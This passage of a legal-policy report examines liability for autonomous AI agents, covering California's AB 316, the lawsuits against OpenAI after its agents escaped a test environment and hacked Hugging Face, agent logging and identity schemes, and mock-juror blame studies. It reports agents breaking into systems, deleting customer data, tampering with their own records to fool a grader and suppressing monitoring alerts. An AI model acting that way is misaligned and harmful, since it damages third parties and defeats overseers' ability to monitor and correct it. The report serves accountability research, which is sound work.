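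Supporters made two main arguments. The first was that an AI system has no bank account or insurance, so if blame could stop at the machine, victims would get nothing and companies would have less reason to be careful. The second was that litigating the defense would be slow and expensive. The Organization for Social Media Safety, another sponsor, did not want to wait decades while companies tested theories about AI's independence in court. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted fewer motions and appeals and earlier settlements. It also cited a chatbot company, Glimpse AI, that had declined to moderate its product's talk of suicide, saying that this would censor the AI's "language and thoughts". The company was speaking to a researcher, not making a legal defense, but its statement does show that companies were willing to talk about AI this way.

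The incentive argument is sound, but it supports a rule that courts were already likely to apply. CITED, a California group that supported the bill, said the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove. How much money the rule saves depends on how clearly a court can separate the argument it bars from the ones it permits.

### The barred argument as a foreseeability argument

The Children's Advocacy Institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. In an ordinary negligence case, the owner could still argue that the dog had always been gentle and that nobody could have expected it to bite. A separate California statute rules out that argument for dog bites by making owners liable whether or not they knew the dog was vicious, but AB 316 has no such clause for AI.

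Suppose a company asks its agent to tidy a list of customers, and the agent finds a competitor's password and copies the competitor's files. In court, the company is not allowed to argue that it isn't liable because the agent acted on its own, but it is allowed to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an act from an agent with such a routine task. Nearly the same evidence would support both arguments: no employee ordered the act or knew about it, and nothing in the task called for a password.

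| Argument by the company | Status under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to do this, so the company did not cause it | Unavailable under (b) |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm | Available under (c)(1) |
| The missing safeguard would not have stopped it | Available under (c)(1) |
| The competitor left its password in public view | Available under (c)(2) |
| The agent's choice was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation | Unclear |

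So a defendant can revive much of the barred argument in a weaker form. Proof that the agent acted alone would end the case if the autonomy defense were valid, but in a dispute over foreseeability it only raises a question, which the plaintiff can answer with earlier incidents, the developer's warnings or the company's own test results. The plaintiff also needs to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as Herbosch argued about negligence. Each publicized break-in by an agent therefore weakens the next defendant's position. Where foreseeability is not an element, as in a simple claim that a company broke a promise, the argument is of little use.

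The last row of the table is harder. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because a later, independent and unforeseeable event, called a superseding cause, was the real cause of the harm. A company that says the agent's own decision was the superseding cause is arguing about causation, which subdivision (c) allows, but it is also asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm, which subdivision (b) forbids. The ban should probably prevail, since subdivision (c) protects only "other" defenses and the ban would otherwise have almost no effect. A judge who took that view would still have to explain to a jury why it may consider the agent's unpredictability for one purpose but not for another.

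### The LASST lawsuit

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation over the break-in in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. This was the earlier of the two suits described here, and Hugging Face has joined neither. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that LASST's suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

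LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's law against hacking, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502). It alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The hacking law lets the owner of a computer or of data sue for its losses. LASST owned neither, so it sues under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

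A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory for an organization that spent resources countering a practice that threatened its existing mission. Spending on the lawsuit itself does not count, so LASST will have to show other spending. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the law, and LASST asks for none. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, or causing such access, and from unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public.

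LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI employees or officers caused them to do so "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In support, it cites decisions by people at OpenAI to run hacking tests without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity, and to give the agents tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. LASST also lists other intrusions, including one in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes code.

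LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI also cannot blame a separate deployer, as a model developer usually could, because it both built and ran the agents. But the ban applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI could argue that the ban does not apply, and LASST would then have to argue that the agents harmed it by diverting its staff time.

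LASST also argues, without relying on the hacking law, that OpenAI acts unfairly by making the rest of the world bear the risks of its experiments. OpenAI had joined other technology leaders in a letter urging organizations to prioritize cyber defense, and LASST objects that OpenAI's own decisions add to the need for it. Unfairness is a vaguer standard than a specific offense, so the judge has more freedom to accept or reject the claim.

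Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Axios that he wants legal mechanisms that tie such harms to a responsible person or company. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". The court had apparently not ruled on any part of the case by early December 2026.

### The State of California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names a hundred unidentified defendants, a routine way to let the State add people or companies later. Its claims are based on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares.

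Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He is answering in advance a defense that AB 316 still allows, that the harm was unforeseeable. The State alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably and destructively, removed protections during experiments, and in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

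Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by saying that it kept its tests under strict control and constant watch. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the State contrasts the 80 incidents with the 27 that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The gap may partly reflect different ways of counting, since a brief escape and a break-in can both count as a loss of control. Still, the deception claim has an advantage over every other claim in the two suits, because it concerns statements that people at OpenAI wrote and approved, which makes the agents' autonomy irrelevant.

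The State can ask for more than LASST can. It seeks orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, it would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If each of a million misled customers counted as a violation by each defendant, it would be $5 billion. The orders may matter more than the money, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

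*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the State appears to be singling out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and the stronger safeguards it has added since the incident, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that the engagement was constructive, saying OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

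Pusateri's answer may persuade the public that OpenAI is no worse than its competitors, but it is risky in court. If every major lab knows that agents escape their tests, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape. Four nonprofits have already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX along with OpenAI because they see the problem as industry-wide. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated November 12, alleges, among other things, that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

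California defendants generally have 30 days to respond in court after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer to the State is not due before mid-December.

### Whose knowledge counts as OpenAI's

The word "knowingly" is the hardest part of LASST's hacking claim. California's Penal Code defines it as knowledge of the facts that make an act an offense. In this case, the person must know that someone or something is entering a computer without permission, but need not know that this is illegal. Courts can usually treat an employee's knowledge as the company's when the employee hacks a competitor for the company's benefit, but it is unclear whose knowledge would count when an AI agent does the hacking.

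LASST's allegation that the agents acted "knowingly" offers one answer. An agent may well have had information that it lacked permission, and its logs might show this. But if the law treats programs only as instruments, they have no knowledge to attribute to a company. The theory is also in tension with AB 316, because LASST would be asking the court to treat the agents as actors with minds to prove the offense, but as mere tools when OpenAI tries to blame them.

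Another answer is that someone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes LASST's case as an allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. The State uses that account as evidence of terrible monitoring, and it may be. But the account is a problem for LASST, because failing to monitor agents is careless but doesn't show that the company knew what they were doing.

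Willful blindness could substitute for proof of actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness was not enough. A California court need not use the same test, but under it an engineer who saw signs of an escape and chose not to look further might be willfully blind, while one who overlooked them would not be. The State's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both. OpenAI's decision to run the tests without classifiers is weaker evidence for LASST than it first seems, because OpenAI could say that it removed them to measure what the models could do, not to keep itself ignorant.

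Knowledge may also be divided among a company's teams. One team may know that the safeguards are off, another that the test environment has a flaw, and a third that unusual traffic is leaving the network. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been reasonably reluctant to do this, because a company can then be held to know something that no person in it ever knew.

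Finally, a company may know that a break-in will happen without knowing which one. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of ending in an escape and a company runs 1,000 independent tests. The chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

The company can be nearly certain that its testing program as a whole will cause an escape, yet truthfully say that an escape was unlikely in any single test. Courts have not settled whether near certainty about the whole program is enough knowledge for an offense like unauthorized access. It seems close to what people ordinarily mean by knowing the consequences of a policy. But if it were always enough, a trucking company that expects at least one fatal accident across its fleet each year would be knowingly killing people.

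AB 316 does not resolve any of this, because it only takes an argument away from the defendant. The plaintiff must still prove that the defendant acted "knowingly." The injunction LASST wants has the same weakness, because an order against "knowingly" causing unauthorized access would not clearly cover another escape that OpenAI failed to notice. An order to monitor every test and keep it off the live internet would avoid the problem.

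The State's suit depends on OpenAI having known a different fact. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which was a decision by people. A California appeals court took a similar approach to public nuisance in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where it asked whether paint companies had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of the hazard, not whether they knew which children would fall ill. This approach makes the State's theory easier to prove than LASST's hacking claim, although a judge may doubt that the risk from software tests resembles lead paint in houses. OpenAI's own publications will help the State. Bonta cites one in which the company said its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

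### Proposals to make companies liable

Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). The warning means that a leading developer considers the question unsettled even with AB 316 in force. It is not an admission that Anthropic expects to lose such a case, because companies describe risks to investors partly to protect themselves from later claims that they hid something.

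Two proposals in Congress would create liability, whereas AB 316 only removes a defense. On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026), the act would make a company liable for break-ins that its AI agents commit. How much it would help a victim like Hugging Face would depend largely on the mental state it requires. If the victim had to prove that the company knew of the intrusion, the difficulty in LASST's case would arise again in federal court. If the victim had to prove only the hack and the company's link to the agent, the company's ignorance would not matter.

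The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, covers a broader range of harms. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Covering unintended actions addresses the problem that LASST faces, because liability would not depend on anyone at the company having meant the harm. The clause would have helped less at PocketOS, which was a customer and arguably not a third party, though the car rental firms might have counted as third parties. Because the clause is aimed at developers, it also leaves open what a deployer owes when it gives a sound model reckless access. Neither proposal was law in early December.

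The argument for such liability is that a developer can test its models, limit them and insure against their failures, while a stranger whose server they enter can do very little. But the developer would have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution, and for some harms that a deployer could have prevented more cheaply. That objection is weak for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. It is stronger when a customer has connected an agent to its own systems. A fair law would need some way to divide the loss in such cases.

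Lopez, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, points out that all these approaches require an owner to sue. California could name OpenAI because the agents were clearly OpenAI's. Lopez imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its own bills, but concedes that nobody has yet documented one.

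## How an agent's action is traced to a person

A court or regulator can question the person behind an agent only after that person is identified. On October 30, 2026, an intruder copied customer records in bulk from an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. WorkOS did not know who was responsible. After it published a notice on November 2, a security researcher wrote in and accepted responsibility, explaining that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher supplied request details and timestamps, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched to the company's logs. The researcher also confirmed deleting the data, but WorkOS's logs could not show the deletion.

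CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out that WorkOS itself did not find the agent's owner. Its logs recorded what the agent did but apparently contained nothing that led to a person.

### One action in a log

An investigator has to establish who gave the agent its task, which instructions were in force, whose credentials it used, what a person approved, and what the agent then did. Suppose a clerk at a furniture wholesaler asks an agent to deal with overdue invoices, and it pays a supplier $48,000 that the company does not owe. A complete log might contain these entries:

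| Entry | What the log records | Who gains if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task, 14:02:07 | The clerk typed "clear the overdue invoices" | The clerk, who could claim to have asked only for a list |
| Instructions | The wholesaler's rules, with no limit on payments | The wholesaler, which could claim to have set a limit |
| Model | The exact version | The developer, which could claim that a later version fixed the fault |
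| Credentials | The finance director's token, valid for any payment | The director, who let the agent use it |
| Approval, 14:02:31 | The clerk clicked "approve" on a screen that hid the amount | The toolmaker, which designed the screen |
| Action, 14:02:32 | The agent ordered the payment, and the bank returned a fraud warning but paid | The bank, which could deny having had doubts |

The approval entry is easy to get wrong. If the log records the clerk's click but not what the screen showed, the clerk looks careless and readers can't see how the toolmaker contributed. If the agent didn't request approval, the log should record that too, because an empty field could also mean that nobody kept the record.

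Logs need to record who gave an agent its task separately from whose credentials it used, because these can be different people. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and found that company agents usually run with the access of whoever created them. One interviewee in health care described how someone with no right to see patient records could get them through a colleague's agent. A log that recorded only credentials would identify the colleague. Of the 370 executives Elsayed and Jones surveyed, 76% rated audit trails critical or highly critical, though this measures demand for logs, not how many companies keep good ones.

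*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents, unlike human ones, can automatically produce detailed records of their work. Those records are reliable only if the agent cannot edit them. Lopez reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader.

Tampering with a log is easier to detect when someone else holds a second copy. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that both the company running an agent and the companies whose tools it uses keep logs. The company running the agent can see everything the agent receives and sends, while a tool's provider sees only the requests that reach it. In the example, the wholesaler could not plausibly deny a payment that also appears in the bank's records.

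### Identifiers and the Agent Name Service

Logs are much more useful if each request carries an identifier that can be traced to an owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an IP address may not reliably identify a single running agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one run of an agent, and compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number. The ID would combine a unique string with other information, such as the deployer's name, past incidents or the agent that created the instance.

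To rely on an ID, the recipient must know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to this agent rather than to an impostor using a copy. Encryption, digital signatures and methods of binding an ID to an agent's output can help with all three. The recipient must also trust the issuer, which is harder to ensure by technical means. Even a genuine ID shows only which agent made a request, so an investigator would still need the log to learn what the user had asked for.

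The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a design for public registries of agents. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took it on in November 2026 with the support of eleven organizations. Under the design in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a company first proves that it controls an internet domain. The registry then issues a certificate linking a version of the agent to that domain, under a name such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, and enters the registration in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. Another company's agent can check these records before it sends money.

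The records prove who controlled the domain, which version they declared, and when, but not who wrote the software. Unlike an instance ID, they also do not distinguish between copies of the same version working for different users.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, contributed to the standard. Its chief strategy and legal officer writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) that businesses could verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. But the monitoring service that Courtney and colleagues describe compares the agent's domain records and published description with the registered ones, not the code the agent is running. A supplier that changed its model without declaring a new version would break the rules, but others might not notice. Registration does not guarantee good behavior either. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable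 identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts.

CircleID presents the WorkOS break-in as an example of the gap that ANS and a rival proposal, DNSid, are meant to fill. Neither is likely to have helped, because an agent that had escaped from a test had no reason to carry a registered name. Registration would matter more if services refused unregistered agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that banks might do this, but acknowledge that an agent could get around it by imitating a human visitor. For now, registries seem better suited to agents that do business openly than to those that break in.

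### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require developers (which the act calls "providers") and deployers to keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

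These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The negotiators also moved the start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Many agents will fall outside these duties. A general coding agent is not normally high-risk, so PocketOS would not have had to keep logs under these rules. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who checked a match. A hiring agent's log could perhaps comply without naming the person who set its task. Deployers also have to keep only the logs "under their control", which excludes records that only a supplier holds. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026)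 similarly argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that the law assigns duties to particular roles, and that these do not neatly fit an agent built from several companies' parts.

### The agent's own account

After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. A model produces a confession the same way it produces any other answer, by generating a likely continuation of the conversation. This conversation already contained the rules, the commands and a request for an explanation, so another model that had deleted nothing could write much the same confession from the transcript. The list adds little evidence, since anyone can compare the rules with the log. A true account of why the agent acted would tell an investigator more, but the stated reasons are the least reliable part of a confession.

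Researchers have tested how accurately models report what drove their behavior. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how another Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

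Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In 2025 the research group METR repeated the hint experiment with hints too complicated for models to use without working through them, and the models nearly always did so in writing. Reasoning that a model writes before a long series of actions is therefore better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. Some practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed valued these reasoning traces above ordinary logs. That is reasonable for debugging, but a trace can still omit a factor that mattered.

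Training can also make a model's confessions more accurate. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model to report separately on whether it had followed its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty. Averaged across their tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it about 4% of the time. Such reports are a promising way to find out that an agent broke a rule, but they do not establish why. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues found that stated reasons also depend on the system prompt, so an auditor would need to see the prompt before relying on them.

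An investigator can test a cause more directly by running the agent again. In the furniture example, they could run it 100 times from the recorded starting point, using a dummy bank account, and another 100 times with a payment limit added to its rules. If the agent made the wrong payment in 30 runs without the limit and in none with it, the missing limit probably contributed to the error. This test requires the exact instructions and model version, but developers regularly retire old versions.

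### Chains of agents and evidence held by the defendant

Suppose the wholesaler's agent had asked another firm's agent to check the invoice, and that agent had consulted a third firm's list of suppliers. The wrong payment could then result from a false entry in a system the wholesaler has never heard of. Connecting the three firms' logs would require each request to carry a shared reference number and a record of the authority that came with it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose links between "ancestor" and "descendant" agents, which would help, but in 2024 Chan, Ezell and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for determining when one agent had created another.

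Getting every firm to keep such records depends on who has authority over those firms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organization, agents of several organizations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A company can impose common logging on its own agents, and members of a marketplace can agree to it, but no central authority can require it on the open internet.

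Jenkins and colleagues argue that records cannot support a liability assessment unless they show with certainty who controlled each part of the work. But civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. If the wholesaler's log shows that its agent sent the right invoice number and received a wrong answer, a court can infer a good deal about the other firm without examining its systems.

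Often the defendant holds the only useful log. California's attorney general has complained about how little OpenAI gave him in response to subpoenas. American courts can order a company to hand over relevant records, and a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the ones it has, but that duty does not usually require it to have created logs. Under the EU's new product liability directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. Herbosch's proposal to make log-keeping part of reasonable care would put similar pressure on American companies.

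Neither approach helps if the log is deleted before anyone discovers the harm. Chan, Ezell and colleagues cite a Google service that, under its "no-logging" terms, kept logs for only 72 hours. WorkOS discovered the intrusion five days after the agent first entered its tool, so a log of that entry kept for 72 hours would already have been deleted.

### Agents with no identifiable owner

The self-copying agent that Lopez imagined would be even harder to trace. So far, the problem in practice has been that an agent has an owner but nobody knows who it is, as at WorkOS. An agent needs a computer to run on, a model and often some money, and each can be traced to an account in somebody's name. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for large deployments of agents and ask the customer to prove that they use identifiers or logs. This would not detect a single agent running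 a downloaded model on a laptop.

Losing control of an agent would not excuse an owner who had launched it carelessly. But if the owner could be traced only as far as a stolen credit card, victims would have nobody to sue. Britain's motor insurers pay into a scheme that compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A legislature could create something similar for agents, though victims would still not get an explanation.

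### Privacy and cost

The more tasks people give to agents, the more the agents' detailed logs reveal about those people's lives. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent, which must be open to audit although its logs may contain intimate facts about patients. Asking cloud companies to watch for agents raises a larger concern, because a few firms dominate that market. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that monitoring those firms' customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

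The usual reply is to keep more detailed records where the risk is higher. Chan, Ezell and colleagues would let investigators see identifiable logs only if they showed a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approved. Jenkins and colleagues suggest separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators may need. A company could keep its logs private and give an outside body only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. These measures limit who sees the data, but someone still has to store it. Monitoring an agent in real time without keeping logs is better for privacy and may prevent harm, but it leaves investigators little to examine.

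If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and each produces a megabyte of text, six months of logs come to about 1.8 terabytes, which costs roughly $40 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Hiring people who can interpret the logs costs far more. ANS also adds work by requiring a new registration whenever the software changes, although Courtney and colleagues describe a toolkit that reduces this to one command.

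A strict identifier requirement could also push users toward a few large certified suppliers. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for keeping certification open to everyone. They also suggest that the law could consider compliance when deciding what a user owes, instead of shutting out agents without identifiers. Small companies would then have a reason to make their agents traceable, but those that didn't would keep access to the services they need.

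## How jurors and onlookers divide blame between people and AI

Even with a complete log, someone still has to judge how much blame each party deserves. In an American negligence trial, a jury usually does this. Outside court, managers, customers and newspaper readers make their own judgments. Psychologists study these judgments by giving people a short written case and asking them to rate or divide the blame. In some of these experiments people readily blame an AI system, while in others they blame a person more for having worked beside an AI.

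### Blame that a jury cannot assign to an AI

An AI system cannot be sued, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied what happens to the blame that jurors would otherwise place on it. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants first learned a simplified version of the negligence test. Each then judged two of four cases in which a victim sued both the user of an AI system and the company that had built and deployed it.

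One case resembles the PocketOS deletion. A restaurant owner, who shares a server with a neighbor's electronics store, gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The system finds the server full, assumes old orders no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the data belongs to the neighbor, who loses $100,000. But the neighbor managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. In the other cases, a scammer fakes a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a man with a kidney condition harms himself by fasting on a friend's advice, and an AI system repeats parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded.

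Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants blamed the AI far more often when it had contributed to the harm. It received some fault in 40% of judgments about the novel and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in only 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the fasting. Some participants treated the AI as independent of its company. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deletion and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35%, but wrote that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

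The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the 100% again among the three remaining parties. They call any movement of the AI's share to someone other than its deployer "blame leakage". Measuring it requires an assumption about where the share should have gone, so they tried two different assumptions.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take all of it. If V and U are the victim's and user's percentages in the first and second rounds, any rise in them is leakage:

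absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

The proportional measure assumes that the three parties should keep their relative shares. If the AI's original percentage was A, each party's share should grow by a factor of 100/(100 − A), and only a rise beyond that is leakage:

proportional leakage = [V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − A)] + [U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − A)]

In the case of the novel, three participants each began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their final divisions differed from one another.

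| What the participant did | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −8 |
| Scaled everyone up | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| Cut the deployer's share | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17 |

For the participant who cut the deployer's share, absolute leakage is (25 − 10) + (45 − 35) = 25 points. This consists of the AI's 15 points, none of which went to the deployer, and 10 points from the deployer's original share. Scaling up the original shares gives 11.8 for the victim and 41.2 for the user, so proportional leakage is (25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2), or about 17 points.

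These differences can greatly change how much a victim collects. Suppose the loss is $100,000, each defendant owes only its own share, and the user cannot pay. The victim would collect $55,000 under the division in the top row, $47,000 under the next and $30,000 under the last.

Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments that gave the AI some fault. Blame moved only to the user in 31 of those 71, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. They found proportional leakage in 26 (27%) of 95 judgments, after excluding two that had given the AI all the fault and so left no other party's share to scale.

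The 73% figure is easy to misread because it includes people who raised everyone's share in proportion. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the AI is more like an employee or a bankrupt defendant. If it is like an employee, the employer should take its whole share. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%, which took the employer past a 60% threshold and made it liable for the full damages. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, American courts usually divide the missing share among the others in proportion. Neither comparison is exact, since the law treats software as an instrument of the people who use it, and those people could be the user as easily as the deployer.

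The 27% is better evidence that people shifted blame away from the deployer, but it comes from 26 judgments, about 7% of those that passed the check. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the blame twice with the AI still on the list, so some people may have changed their answers on reflection, not because the AI was removed. Real jurors never see the AI on the verdict form. A group that divided blame among only three parties from the start would have shown whether people who never had the chance to blame the AI also blame its deployer less.

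In a final round, some participants learned that a rule with a fault threshold applied, such as one that gives a victim nothing at 50% fault. A calculator showed them what their percentages meant in dollars. Few used this information to change who got paid, with only 10 of 258 judgments moving across a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 by participants who had not heard of one. None of the participants who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, so the victim could still be paid, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming a promise about data safety that was not in the case.

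Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. That seems fair, though across all the rules combined, the threshold did produce a small shift in victims' favor. The proposal would protect victims when blame leaks to a user who cannot pay, but not when it leaks to the victims themselves, which reduces what they can claim from anyone.

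### The Path Model of Blame

The researchers used the Path Model of Blame, a psychological account of how people assign blame, to help choose the facts of each case. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe described its main steps in 2012 and developed it fully in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In the model, an observer notices that something has broken a norm, decides who caused it, and asks whether that party acted intentionally. If so, the amount of blame depends on the party's reasons, and a good justification greatly reduces it. If the harm was unintentional, the observer asks whether the party should have prevented it and then whether the party could have.

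Nguyen and colleagues used these questions to rank parties by blame. Parties that did not cause the harm rank lowest, and those that caused it intentionally rank highest. Parties that caused it unintentionally fall in between, and they rank higher if they had either a duty or the ability to prevent the harm, and higher still if they had both. In the deletion case, the store owner had both, because he had promised to manage the server and could have made backups. The AI company and the restaurant owner each had the ability but, as the case was written, no duty. The model therefore predicts that the store owner, who was also the victim, will get the most blame, and participants gave him 41% on average once the AI was gone.

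The ranking predicted well which party would get more blame. With the AI excluded, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The ranking was much worse at predicting equal blame. Two parties with the same answers to every question received shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance.

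The model also doesn't easily explain why blame shifts to victims. Removing the AI doesn't change what the victim should or could have done, yet the victim's share of blame rose more than proportionally in 13 of the 95 judgments. Victims may be a special case. Niemi and Young (2014) suggested in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, a reply to the 2014 theory, that some cases they had studied may be exceptions to standard models of blame.

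It is also hard to decide what an AI "could have" done. Some mock jurors judged whether the AI had been careless as they would judge a person, while others thought it could do only what its deployer permitted. They disagreed about the AI's autonomy, or how free it was to choose its own actions. Other researchers have tested how much that autonomy matters.

### Who chose the illegal means

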